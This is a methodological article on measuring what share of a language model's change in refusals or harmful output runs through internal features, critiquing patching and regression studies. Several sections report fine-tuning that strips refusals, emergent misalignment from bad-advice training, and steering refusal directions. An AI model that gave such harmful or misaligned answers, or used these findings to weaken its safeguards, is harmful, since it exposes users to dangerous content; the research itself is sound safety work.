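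Artificial test models may hide the problem. Some benchmarks for these methods use small transformers that researchers compile from hand-written programs, so that the right answer is known. Of 129 such programs, 99 showed no interaction.

### Restored margins and restored refusals

Many patching experiments record a logit difference at a single token instead of a rate. Measuring a rate is slow because it requires generating and labelling a full answer for every patch and prompt. For refusals, the logit difference is the refusal margin, which is the model's logit for refusal-type first words minus its logit for compliance-type ones.

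In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) give a common reason for preferring logits to probabilities: a model's computations are linear in logits until the final step. That makes logits convenient for comparing components, but a share of the logit margin can be very different from a share of the refusals.

In two invented cases, a model refuses whenever its margin is above zero, and every prompt has the same margin. Fine-tuning lowers the margin by 10 in both. A researcher patches one feature in the fine-tuned model back to its value before fine-tuning.

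| | Margin before fine-tuning | Margin after | Patch adds | Margin with patch | Margin restored | Refusals restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | +8 | −2 | 3 | +1 | 30% | 100% |
| Case B | +2 | −8 | 7 | −1 | 70% | 0% |

The feature in case B accounts for more than twice as much of the change in the margin as the feature in case A, but restoring it brings back no refusals. In case A, a much smaller shift in the margin is enough to bring back refusals because the fine-tuned model was already close to refusing.

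These results are extreme partly because the rule for refusing has a sharp threshold. If the model instead samples its first word from its probabilities, and only the two types of word are possible, the margin is the log-odds of refusing. In case A, the refusal rate then falls from almost 100% to 11.9%, and the patch raises it to 73.1%, recovering 69% of the loss. In case B, the rate falls from 88.1% to almost zero, and the patch raises it to 26.9%, recovering 31% of the loss, so the ranking of the two features still reverses.

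The patches are exact, so these percentages contain no approximation error. In case A, 30% is the correct share of the margin. It would be wrong only as the share of refusals the feature accounts for. Margins vary across a real set of prompts, so the share of refusals depends on how many prompts' margins change sign under the patch, which can't be read from the average margin.

A researcher can record several measures in the same experiment so that readers can see whether they agree. Kumaran and colleagues did this when studying how Gemma 3 27B states its confidence in an answer. They replaced the activations for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which cut the stated confidence to the lowest class and changed the first word of the confidence rating in every trial. They then restored one activation at a time and reported the logit difference, how often the first word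 still differed, and the stated confidence. Restoring the activation at the line break after the answer partly recovered all three measures, while restoring a control position one token later recovered essentially nothing. Because the measures agree here, the choice between them matters less.

Even a refusal rate based on the first word can misclassify answers, because a model can open with "Sure" and then refuse, or apologize and then help. If the claim is about harmful answers, the researcher has to generate full answers and label them, at least for the few patches the claim depends on.

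### Attribution patching, the shortcut

Exact patching requires a separate run for every component on every prompt, and a large model has many thousands of components. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives the slope of the output score with respect to every activation. The estimate multiplies the slope by the distance the patch would move the activation:

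estimated effect = ∇F(a) · δ

Here F is the output score as a function of the activation a, ∇F is its slope, and δ is the change the patch would make. This is a first-order estimate because it assumes the slope stays constant along the path.

Among methods that work on a model's internals, attribution patching is the most similar to the rare-outcome approximation. Both replace a curve with a simpler one that fits well near one point, and both can fail when the quantities are large. An exact answer also exists in both cases.

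Attribution patching otherwise differs, because its error depends on how far the patch moves the activation and how much the network's response curves along the way. A rare outcome can even increase the error. In case B, the fine-tuned model refuses 0.03% of the time. The probability curve is almost flat there, so multiplying its slope by 7 predicts that the patch will add 0.23 percentage points, while the true gain is 26.9 points. In case A, where refusals are more common, the same method predicts 31.5 points and the true gain is 61.2. Using the margin as the score would remove both errors if the margin changed linearly.

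Attribution patching can't directly estimate a share of labelled harm, because a yes-or-no label has no useful slope. Unlike the epidemiologists' shortcut, it is easy to check, because a researcher can run the exact patch.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with exact patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. An error that large would make a true share of 44% appear to be 10%.

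Most of the error came from nonlinearity in later layers, and the curvature of the patched component itself predicted it poorly. Zhang and Wang therefore add a second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where H describes how the slope changes across the whole downstream network. On a number-comparison task in Gemma 2 2B, the correction reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. But on the names task in Pythia 410M, where the patches were unusually large, it increased the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the path into five steps and correcting each one lowered that error to 18%.

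The errors are also unevenly distributed. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives a small GPT-2 example in which four components account for 80% of the total error. A particular component can therefore have a large error even when the average across all components is low. Averaging over more prompts may not reduce that error, because a component's error tends to be in the same direction on different prompts of the same task.

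Their method uses this regularity by patching some components exactly, measuring how far off the estimates were, and using those errors to adjust the remaining estimates. On single prompts in Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual-recall task, but raised it by 52% on the names task in one Qwen model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that selection bias caused the increase, because they had learned the corrections from prompts with large estimated effects.

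Exact patching is a simpler way to measure a mediated share. Attribution patching is useful for searching through thousands of candidates, but a claim about a share usually concerns one feature or a handful. Patching those exactly requires one extra run per prompt for each direction of patching, so there is little reason to base a published share on attribution patching's estimate.

### Directions trained to change the output

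Exact patching can still exaggerate a feature's effect if the researcher chose the feature for having a large effect. Distributed alignment search, a popular method, trains a direction in activation space so that patching along it moves the model's answer as far as possible towards its answer to the other prompt. Patching along this direction often has a larger effect than copying the entire activation, even though the direction is only part of it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that on one benchmark the direction's score is typically two to three times that of the whole activation.

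Their small two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Changing the prompt moves the activation one unit along the first axis and not at all along the second. The output rises by one for each unit along either axis, so copying the whole activation raises the output by one.

If we patch only along a direction 22.5° from the first axis, the patch moves the activation by 0.924, the component of its change along that direction. This moves the activation 0.854 along the first axis and 0.354 along the second, so the output rises by the sum, 1.207. The extra effect comes from moving the activation along the second axis, which the change of prompt did not do. Patching the remaining part of the change, at right angles to the chosen direction, would lower the output by 0.207 and bring the total back to 1.

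Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, in general and to first order, if an activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others is in the opposite direction. Training that rewards a larger effect finds such parts, whether or not they represent the concept more cleanly.

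They tested this at the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation reproduces the total effect exactly. On a movie-review task in six small models, the trained direction's effect was 2.0 to 4.8 times the total effect. They then changed only the training objective, from maximising the change to matching the total effect. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess.

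A share of 300% at the last layer is obviously suspect, but the same threefold inflation is harder to notice earlier in a network. If copying the whole activation at some layer carries 20% of the effect and a trained direction there carries 60%, the 60% looks reasonable on its own. Tanyel and Ayvaz found inflated effects at most of the sites they tested inside the networks, including some where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

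A trained direction is therefore best compared with the whole activation at the same place, since replacing the whole activation involves no training. The effect of that replacement isn't a strict upper limit on the effect of a part, because the rest of the activation may work against the feature. It can also exceed 100%, and in one Pythia model it reached about 120% at two middle layers. But when a trained direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, the researcher has to show that the excess comes from the network and not from the training objective.

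## What experiments on refusal and harm have reported

Experiments on refusal and harm report many percentages that resemble mediated shares of a rate, but most measure something else, such as a share of a logit margin. Others depend on how strongly the researchers steered a feature. The closest to a mediated share is 36%, the portion of a fine-tuned model's misalignment that disappears when a researcher deletes a few directions from its activations.

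### Nearly all of a margin

Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse about 10,000 harmful requests, which brought its harmful-response rate on a standard benchmark to 0%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the rate to 59.6%. To locate the change, they patched the aligned model's activations into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, at the position where the model generates its first word. Patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the refusal margin.

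This matches the definition of the mediated share, except that the outcome is the margin, so 96.9% is a natural indirect share of the margin. The reverse patch, which measures the pure indirect effect, made the aligned model's margin negative.

However, the figure is weak evidence of where fine-tuning changed the model. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix come between the final layer and the model's choice of word, so the patch replaces nearly everything that determines the first word. Even if fine-tuning had changed only the first layer, patching the final layer would have restored the whole margin.

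Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer's computation is the dominant cause of the change. Better evidence for this is that patches at earlier layers restored less, which means the later layers, or information reaching them from other tokens, contributed to the change.

They give no harmful-response rate for the patched model, but another of their experiments shows why the margin can't be used in its place. When they made the fine-tuned model open its answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", the harmful rate fell from 59.6% to 2.12%. In a version of the model aligned on only 256 safety examples, the same opening cut the rate from 85.70% to only 34.85%. Restoring the margin on the first word could therefore remove nearly all the harmful answers in one model and leave many of them in another.

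*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) also reports similar increases in margin alongside very different rates of misaligned answers. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad data from four domains, and separately on a matched mixture of harmless data. The margin measured how much more probable a set of misaligned answers was under the model than a matched set of aligned ones. Nadaf reports that the harmless data raised this margin about 86% as much as the bad data did, but a judge labelled only 1.0% of answers misaligned after the harmless data, against 26.9% after the bad data.

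### Distances between next-word distributions

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, use the language of mediation analysis but a different kind of outcome. They paired harmful requests with versions in which a few changed words made the request harmless. They then patched activations from the harmless run into the harmful one, for whole layers, for blocks within layers and for small groups of neurons. Their indirect effect is

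|P(harmful) − P(harmless)| − |P(patched) − P(harmless)|

Each P is the model's list of probabilities for the next word, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between two lists across the vocabulary. This distance runs from 0, when the lists are identical, to 2, when no word has a nonzero probability in both. A positive effect means the patch moved the harmful run's distribution closer to the harmless run's.

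In six Qwen and Llama models, the largest positive effects came from late layers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they reached about 0.15 for the late MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately). Ganguli and Moraffah don't divide this effect by the starting distance, so it isn't a share. Dividing would give a share of that distance rather than of a harm rate.

A distance can stay the same when a model goes from refusing to complying. Suppose a model always begins its answer to the harmless request with "Here" and its answer to the harmful one with "Sorry". If a patch makes it begin the second answer with "Sure", the model now complies, but the distance is still 2, so the indirect effect is zero.

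The sign of the effect is also ambiguous. Ganguli and Moraffah read a positive effect as evidence that a component contributes to harmful behaviour. But if the model normally refuses the harmful request, a patch that moves its next-word distribution towards the one for the harmless request may have removed a refusal that the component was producing.

Their case study compares a request for a bomb-making tutorial with one for a book-making tutorial. The largest effect, 0.26, came from a patch that changed the most probable next word from "calor" to "shelter". Neither word opens a refusal or obviously begins a harmful answer.

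Ganguli and Moraffah's result for the final layer is also hard to reconcile with the procedure they describe. They report replacing all of a layer's activations with those from the harmless run. At the final layer, this should reproduce the harmless run's distribution exactly and give the largest possible effect, but the effect was negative in every model. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, restored nearly the whole margin at that layer. Ganguli and Moraffah suggest that the patch disrupts the model's safety computations, but almost no computation happens after the final layer. A mismatch between the two prompts' token positions, or a patch that replaced something other than the layer's full output, could explain the result.

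Ganguli and Moraffah used a judge in a separate test, where steering the late layers towards harmlessness improved the models' defence by about 4%. That figure measures how well steering works, not what share of another change's effect runs through an internal mechanism.

### A rise in refusals after one added word

Some researchers have traced refusal largely to a single direction in activation space. Others dispute this and find several directions or a more distributed representation. Two recent studies report what percentage of refusals depend on such a direction, but they use different denominators.

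Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied prompt changes instead of fine-tuning. Adding one harm-related word unrelated to the request raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points across eight models. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model on which they developed the method, the refusal rate averaged 39% without the word, and adding it at the end of the prompt raised the rate by about 30 points. They then moved the activations back along a direction shared by harm-related words, which removed 41% to 92% of the rise, depending on the model.

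This percentage correctly uses a change in a rate as its denominator, and a judge labelled actual responses. The researchers derived the direction from differences between words, without reference to refusals, so they didn't select it for having a large effect. Random directions of the same size changed refusal rates by at most two points.

The problem with treating the 41% to 92% as a mediated share is the numerator, which was measured at a dose of 1.5. A dose of 1 is the average distance that a harm-related word moves the model's activations compared with a neutral word. Measuring a mediated share requires undoing only the movement that the added word caused. Half of the 1.5 dose always removed less of the rise. If the effect were proportional to the dose, which it need not be, a dose of 1 would have removed about 27% to 61%.

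Even a dose of 1 would only approximate the mediated share, because it moves every prompt by the same amount. The added word moves some prompts further than others, and measuring the mediated share requires returning each prompt to its own position before the word was added.

In a further test on Qwen3.5-4B, Zhang and colleagues closed the average gap between prompts containing a harm-related word and otherwise identical prompts containing a neutral word. They moved the harm-related prompts halfway back and the neutral prompts halfway forward. Refusals fell by 8.0 points in one group and rose by 8.6 in the other. Dividing the combined 16.6 points by the original difference in refusal rates would give something close to a mediated share, though each half of the movement was made in a different version of the prompt.

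Their label counts a response as a refusal if it contains an explicit refusal, even if the model then provides what the user asked for. This matters for safety because a share of these refusals is not a share of the requests that the model turned down.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, reported that 69% of Llama 3 8B's refusals depended on one direction before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model on three tasks in succession, mixing in examples of refusals and of harmless requests answered normally. Afterwards, the model refused every harmful test prompt, but only 6% of those refusals depended on the direction.

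These percentages are shares of all of a model's refusals, not of the change that fine-tuning caused. Llama's refusal rate on the test prompts had risen only from 97% to 100%, so there was almost no change to divide up.

The drop from 69% to 6% is still relevant to mediated shares because it means a direction can have a large effect in the original model and almost none in the fine-tuned one. The natural and pure indirect effects can then differ greatly, and a researcher who tests only one of the two models won't notice.

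A low refusal rate makes this kind of percentage unstable. After ordinary fine-tuning, Mistral 7B refused only 15% of harmful prompts, and the fraction of refusals that depended on the direction was −29%, meaning that refusals increased when the researchers removed the direction. That increase is only about four percentage points (29% of 15%), or two or three of the 60 test prompts.

How much a direction changes also doesn't indicate how safe the model is. One training method left Mistral's direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 (1 means identical), and the model still complied with 46.7% of harmful requests. Another method rotated the direction much further, to a similarity of 0.718, and the model complied with 1.0% of them.

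### Persona features before and after steering

Research on emergent misalignment comes closer to showing how much of the harm runs through a feature, because it measures judged rates of harmful output in models that fine-tuning has made worse. But most of it still reports the effect of steering a feature as strongly as is useful.

Wang and colleagues plotted GPT-4o's misalignment rate against how strongly they steered the toxic persona feature. They chose the greatest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. That limit doesn't depend on how far fine-tuning had moved the feature, so the drop in misalignment at that strength isn't the numerator of a mediated share.

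In their experiments with mixed training data, the feature was already substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared only once somewhere between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad. At 5%, there is therefore no total effect on the measured rate for the feature to account for.

Vetter and colleagues give rates before and after steering. They fine-tuned open-weight models on subtly harmful medical advice and compared them with copies fine-tuned on good medical advice. They then steered by strengthening features that the bad advice had suppressed. The last column below expresses the fall in misalignment as if it were a share of the original rise.

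| Model | After good advice | After bad advice | After bad advice, with steering | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42% | 22.92% | 1.67% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.00% | 20.74% | 2.50% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00% | 27.50% | 1.25% | 95% |

The apparent shares are large, but Vetter and colleagues tried a range of steering strengths and did not match them to how much the bad advice had suppressed each feature. In Gemma 2, steering away from a quite different feature, associated with megalomaniacal declarations, also brought the rate close to 1%. By the same arithmetic, each feature would account for about 95% of the effect. Both shares could be this large if the harmful output depends on both features at once, but steering each one too strongly would produce the same numbers.

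Adding a feature to a well-behaved model and removing it from a misaligned one also had different results. The features that induced the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not suppress it across the three kinds of bad advice. Steering doesn't measure the pure or natural indirect effect, but this mismatch is a reason to expect the two to differ.

### Thirty-six per cent or all of it

Nadaf's study comes closest to measuring a mediated share, and it also reports a more striking result on a different question. Nadaf extracted a "persona subspace", a small set of directions, from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning, by showing the model identical text under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and comparing the activations. After fine-tuning on bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time.

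Nadaf then deleted the subspace from the activations at two different stages:

| When Nadaf deleted the subspace | Misalignment removed | Same test with a random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout fine-tuning | 100% (27.7% to 0.0%) | About 1% |
| Only afterwards, while the model answered | 36.0% | −1.6% |

The 100% isn't a mediated share, because a mediated share leaves the fine-tuned model's weights alone, while deleting the subspace during training changes what the model learns and produces a different model. This one had not even learned to give bad advice in the narrow field it trained on, where its rate of bad advice fell from 90.2% to zero. The effect of a change made during training also depends on how the optimiser responds to it. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a persona direction during training *raised* misalignment, from 24%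 to 51%.

The 36.0% figure comes from judged answers by a fixed fine-tuned model. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts at a standard set of questions, so a percentage of the fine-tuned model's misalignment rate is nearly the same as a percentage of the rise caused by fine-tuning. Nadaf deleted the subspace instead of resetting it to its value in the original model, so the figure is not a mediated share. If the original model still gives no misaligned answers when the subspace is deleted, 36.0% is what VanderWeele calls the proportion eliminated.

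That quantity is useful to a developer who wants to know what deleting the subspace would achieve. It equals the mediated share only if the original model's activations had no component in the subspace, or if that component made no difference to the fine-tuned model's answers. Patching the original model's values into the subspace on each prompt would show whether the two are equal.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.6% to 51.9%. Nadaf notes that the other 64% could run through other routes, or could remain because deleting the subspace at that stage is a weak intervention. The judge adds uncertainty because it used only about ten alignment scores. With a cutoff of 30 points, the misalignment rate mostly reflects how often the judge gave one particular score.

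Nadaf also tested the opposite direction by adding the subspace to the original model in increasing doses. Misalignment rose from 0.3% to 5.6%, then 19.8% and 45.4%. Dividing these rates by 27.7% would give "shares" of 1%, 20%, 71% and 164%. Only the dose that matches the shift that fine-tuning produces could give the pure indirect effect, and because the curve is so steep, a small error in the dose would greatly change the result.

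### What a rare-outcome formula would do to these results

The researchers got all of these numbers by altering models and then scoring or counting the outputs, not by using a rare-outcome formula. We can therefore only infer how much the formula would distort results like theirs.

Several of these studies start from a rate of exactly 0%, which has no finite log-odds, so the share on the log-odds scale is undefined even before any approximation. Suppose we treat Nadaf's 36.0% as a mediated share and convert the rates to log-odds. The share is then 13% if the original model's true misalignment rate is 0.5%, and 7% if it is 0.01%. Both rates are consistent with finding no misaligned answers in 400. On the rate scale, choosing one rate over the other changes the share by less than one percentage point.

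An invented feature can show the error from the approximation itself. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer are −5 + 2·X + 4·M, and fine-tuning raises the feature's frequency from 2% to 80%. The harmful rate rises from 1.2% to 59.4%, much as it did for Guo and colleagues. The results are:

| Calculation | Feature's share |
|---|---|
| Exact, on the rate scale | 91.6% |
| Exact, on the log-odds scale | 64.9% |
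| Rare-outcome formula, counting harmful answers | 60.4% |
| Rare-outcome formula, counting harmless answers | 43.2% |

If we count harmful answers, the formula is off by less than five points, while the choice of scale makes a difference of 27 points. A study of refusal would count refusals instead, which are nearly universal before fine-tuning. If every harmless answer in this example is a refusal, the formula applied to refusals understates the log-odds share by almost 22 points.

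### The reported numbers compared

| Study | Change studied | Mediator | Outcome and starting rate | Reported number | Mediated share of a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples | Final-layer activation | Refusal margin; harmful rate starts at 0% | 96.9% restored | No, a share of the margin |
| Ganguli and Moraffah | Harmful or harmless request | Layers, blocks and neurons | Distance between next-word distributions; no rate | Up to 0.26 in the case study | No, an undivided distance |
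| Zhang and colleagues | One added word | Position along a direction | Refusal rate; 39% in the development model | 41% to 92% of the rise removed | Right denominator, but the dose is too large |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Fine-tuning on three tasks | One refusal direction | Refusal rate; 97% in Llama | 69% of refusals before, 6% after | No, a share of all refusals |
| Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning on bad advice or code | Toxic persona feature | Judged misalignment | Rates at a range of steering strengths | No, coherence sets the dose |
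| Vetter and colleagues | Bad or good medical advice | Single features | Judged misalignment; 0% to 0.42% | 22.92% to 1.67% in Llama | No, the dose isn't matched |
| Nadaf, deletion during training | Fine-tuning on bad advice | Persona subspace | Judged misalignment; 0% | 27.7% to 0.0% | No, the model learns something else |
| Nadaf, deletion afterwards | Fine-tuning on bad advice | Persona subspace | Judged misalignment; 0% | 36.0% removed | Close, but deleted instead of reset |

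## Estimating the share from logged model outputs

An analyst who can't rerun the models with activations replaced has to estimate the share by regression, using only a log of prompts, answers, harm labels and readings of an internal feature. Rare-outcome formulas are most tempting in this situation. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of this kind. Its mediators are behaviours of AI agents rather than activations, but the statistical problem is the same.

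One study compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and the safety score was the fraction of sepsis cases the program caught. Single agents scored 24.1 percentage points higher than teams on average. To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was failing patients, and tried to fix it.

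They then regressed the safety scores of 1,054 runs on the type of team and the underlying model, first without the three behaviours and then with them. Adding the behaviours reduced the single agents' advantage from 24.1 points to 3.9, so they reported that the behaviours mediated 84% of the advantage.

The same arithmetic gives percentages below 0% or above 100% when the total effect is small. For Claude Opus 4.6, adding a group chat lowered the team's score by 2.8 points before the adjustment and by 10.4 after it, so the mediated percentage was −270%. For another model, it was 149%. On a second task, building a news recommender, one mediated percentage was 111%, with a total effect of only 1.5 points.

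Srinivasan and colleagues caution that the mediated share isn't causal. They assigned the team types at random, but "these behaviors are observed rather than assigned". A team that is unusually careful in one run might both test its program and write a better one to begin with, and the regression would attribute both benefits to the testing.

### Comparing regressions with and without the mediator

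Their calculation is the difference method, which estimates the share as

1 − (intervention's coefficient with the mediator included) / (intervention's coefficient without it)

The safety score is continuous, so linear regression is an option. If the intervention doesn't affect the mediator, adding the mediator to the regression leaves the intervention's coefficient unchanged, apart from sampling error. A drop in the coefficient can therefore measure mediation, provided that nothing confounds the mediator and the outcome and that the mediator has the same effect with and without the intervention.

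An evaluator with yes-or-no harm labels would probably use logistic regression instead, where non-collapsibility makes the method unreliable. For example, the method gave a share of −12.5% to a feature that fine-tuning had not changed. *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect* explains that non-collapsibility pushes the intervention's odds ratio away from 1. This shift can partly cancel the change from real mediation.

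Nevo and colleagues describe the problem as whether both regressions can be correct at once. This is possible for linear regressions if the mediator's average is a linear function of the intervention and the other variables. Logistic regressions generally can't both be correct, though they can both be approximately correct when the outcome is rare.

A trial of a school drug-prevention programme with 864 pupils, reported in *Statistical Mediation Analysis for Models with a Binary Mediator*, shows how large the error can be. The mediator was whether a pupil intended to smoke, and the outcome was whether the pupil was smoking a month later. Smoking was common, at 22.4% without the programme and 14.8% with it, and more than half of those who intended to smoke did so. The programme's odds ratio was 0.603 without the mediator in the regression and 0.682 with it, so the difference method puts intention's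 share at 24%. Calculating the average rates from the published counts and then converting them to log-odds gives 40%.

Another shortcut multiplies two logistic coefficients, the programme's effect on intention and intention's effect on smoking. It gives a share of 76% for the same pupils. The units don't match, because the first coefficient measures a change in the log-odds of intending to smoke, while the second applies to intention itself, which runs from 0 to 1.

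The difference method is sometimes more accurate than this. In simulations with a normally distributed mediator and an outcome rate of 25%, Nevo and colleagues found little bias when there were enough cases and the true share was above about 20%. The method performed worst when the mediator strongly predicted the outcome but the exposure had little effect on the mediator. In one such setting, with an outcome rate of 10% and a true share of 10%, its error was nearly five percentage points larger than the product method's.

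### A procedure for common outcomes

The alternative is to predict the average rates first and calculate the share from them. Abécassis, Zenati and colleagues (2025), in *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators*, call this approach g-computation. For a log of two models' answers to the same prompts, it works as follows:

1. Choose the scale, and choose between the natural and pure indirect effect, before seeing any results.
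2. Fit a model that predicts whether the feature is on, given which language model answered and what kind of prompt it was.
3. Fit a model that predicts whether the answer is harmful, given the language model, the feature, their interaction and the kind of prompt.
4. For each prompt, use the two fitted models and the mediation formula to predict the harmful rate for each required combination of language model and feature distribution. Average each rate over all prompts. The natural share needs three averages and the pure share needs the fourth.
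5. Convert the averages to the chosen scale, then subtract and divide.
6. Draw many new sets of prompts at random from the original set, with replacement. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on each to get a confidence interval.
7. Repeat the analysis with harmless answers as the outcome. On the rate and log-odds scales, the share should not change.
8. Report the average rates beside the share.

In step 6, all the answers to a prompt have to stay together. A prompt that gets a harmful answer from one model is more likely to get one from the other, so answers to the same prompt are not independent.

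Here is an invented log of 400 prompts, each answered once by the original model and once by the fine-tuned one. Half are direct requests and half are role-play requests.

| Prompts | Model | Harmful answers, feature on | Harmful answers, feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Original | 6 of 20 (30%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |
| Direct | Fine-tuned | 56 of 80 (70%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| Role-play | Original | 36 of 60 (60%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
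| Role-play | Fine-tuned | 126 of 140 (90%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |

With so few categories, the fitted models can reproduce these percentages exactly. We need to predict the harmful-output rate the fine-tuned model would have if the feature were as common as it was before fine-tuning. For direct requests, the feature was on 10% of the time, so the rate is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25%. For role-play, it was on 30% of the time, so the rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%. The average over all prompts is 47.0%.

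| | Feature as in the original model | Feature as after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.0% | 36.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 47.0% | 60.5% |

Fine-tuning raises the harmful rate by 31.5 points. The natural indirect effect is 13.5 of those points, so the feature's share is 42.9% on the rate scale. On the log-odds scale, the share is 41.3%. The pure indirect effect is only 7.0 points, or 22.2% of the increase, because the feature raises the harmful rate more in the fine-tuned model than in the original.

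That is why the outcome model needs an interaction term. A linear difference method without one, like the one in *Aligning AI Teams*, gives 36.1% on these counts. This lies between the natural and pure shares because the regression fits a single intermediate effect for the feature, although the feature's effect differs between the two models.

The estimate is also imprecise. Treating all 800 answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 57% for the natural share, although the same data estimate the total effect to within about six points. Cui, Yang and Yang (2026) point out in *Power and sample size calculations for causal mediation analysis* that a sample large enough for the total effect may be much too small for the indirect one. Resampling whole prompts would give a better interval, but this requires knowing which prompts drew harmful answers from both models,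 which the table doesn't record.

### Exact formulas and weighting

The exact log-odds formulas use the same two regressions and would be enough if all prompts were alike. With different kinds of prompts, they give a separate share for each kind, here 43.7% for direct requests and 40.4% for role-play. Because log-odds effects are non-collapsible, an analyst can't average them across kinds of prompts to get the overall effect. Fine-tuning raises the log-odds of harm by about 1.6 for each kind but by only 1.32 for all prompts together. The procedure above avoids this problem by averaging rates before converting them to log-odds.

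Weighting needs no model of the outcome at all. It keeps the fine-tuned model's actual answers but counts some more than others, so that the feature appears as often as it did in the original model. Each answer's weight is

(chance of its feature reading in the original model) / (chance of that reading in the fine-tuned model)

Both chances are for prompts of the same kind. In the invented log, fine-tuning raised the chance that the feature is on for a direct request from 0.1 to 0.4, so an answer to a direct request gets a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 if the feature is on and 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 if it is off. For role-play prompts, the weights are 0.43 with the feature on and 2.33 with it off. The weighted harmful answers add up to 188 out of 400, which is again 47.0%.

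Weighting the answers doesn't require specifying how the feature affects harm, so there is no interaction term to leave out by mistake. However, a few heavily weighted answers can dominate the result. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 255, so the 400 answers provide about as much information as 255 equally weighted ones.

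Linden (2026), in *Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis*, tested how well the method works when its assumptions don't fully hold. When the model that predicts the mediator omitted a strong nonlinear term, weighting removed only about 20% of the bias in the indirect effect. Grouping similar observations and using the observed proportions in each group removed 65% to 88% of the bias across his tests of misspecified models.

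Even a correctly specified model gave extreme weights in simulations where the spread of a continuous mediator differed strongly between the treated and untreated groups. With 5,000 observations, the smallest effective sample size averaged 15.5% of the observations being weighted, and even bootstrap standard errors were much too small. Activations could easily show such a difference in spread, since fine-tuning can change how widely they vary as well as their average.

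When the distribution of activations is hard to model, the analyst can estimate the weights without modeling the mediator. The analyst trains a classifier to predict which language model produced an activation, then uses Bayes' rule to convert the classifier's odds into the weights. If the classifier can nearly always tell the two models apart, the fine-tuned model almost never produces the old model's activations, so the log contains hardly any evidence about what it would do with them. This limits any analysis of the log, including an outcome regression, which will still give an answer but only by extrapolating.

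Abécassis and colleagues compared many estimators in simulations. Those that combine outcome models with weights did well in most settings, and they can still work when some of their component models are wrong. They are a sensible choice when prompts differ in many ways, but they don't correct for a common cause missing from the log.

### Causes missing from the log

If the log didn't record which prompts were role-play, the estimated share would rise from 42.9% to 54.9%, for the same reason as in the earlier example of provocative prompts.

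Recording more about each prompt reduces this error, but the analyst can't adjust for every variable this way. Fine-tuning might change a second internal feature that affects both the first feature and the answer. Abécassis and colleagues point out that such a feature is another mediator. The usual methods can estimate how much of the effect runs through the two features together, but without further assumptions they can't isolate everything that runs through the first, including the part that reaches it through the second.

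If the log stores a feature's average activation over the whole answer, the harmful text may have activated the feature, rather than the feature causing the harmful text. Measuring the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, rules this out.

*Aligning AI Teams* reports a result that may reflect such a reversal. Among runs with the same record on testing and fixing, those in which an agent noticed harm scored 17.6 points lower. The outcome more likely affected the supposed mediator than the other way around, because agents can notice missed patients only if the program is missing them, and noticing a problem is unlikely to make a program worse.

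### Misread features and mislabelled answers

The feature reading in a log often comes from a probe, which is sometimes wrong. *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2024) cites earlier work showing that random misreading of an on-off mediator makes the indirect effect look too small and the direct effect too large. The analysis counts some of the effect that runs through the mediator as direct.

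The error can be large even with a fairly good probe. Suppose the probe in the invented log detects the feature 80% of the time when it is on and gives a false positive 10% of the time when it is off. The expected share then falls from 42.9% to 20.0%.

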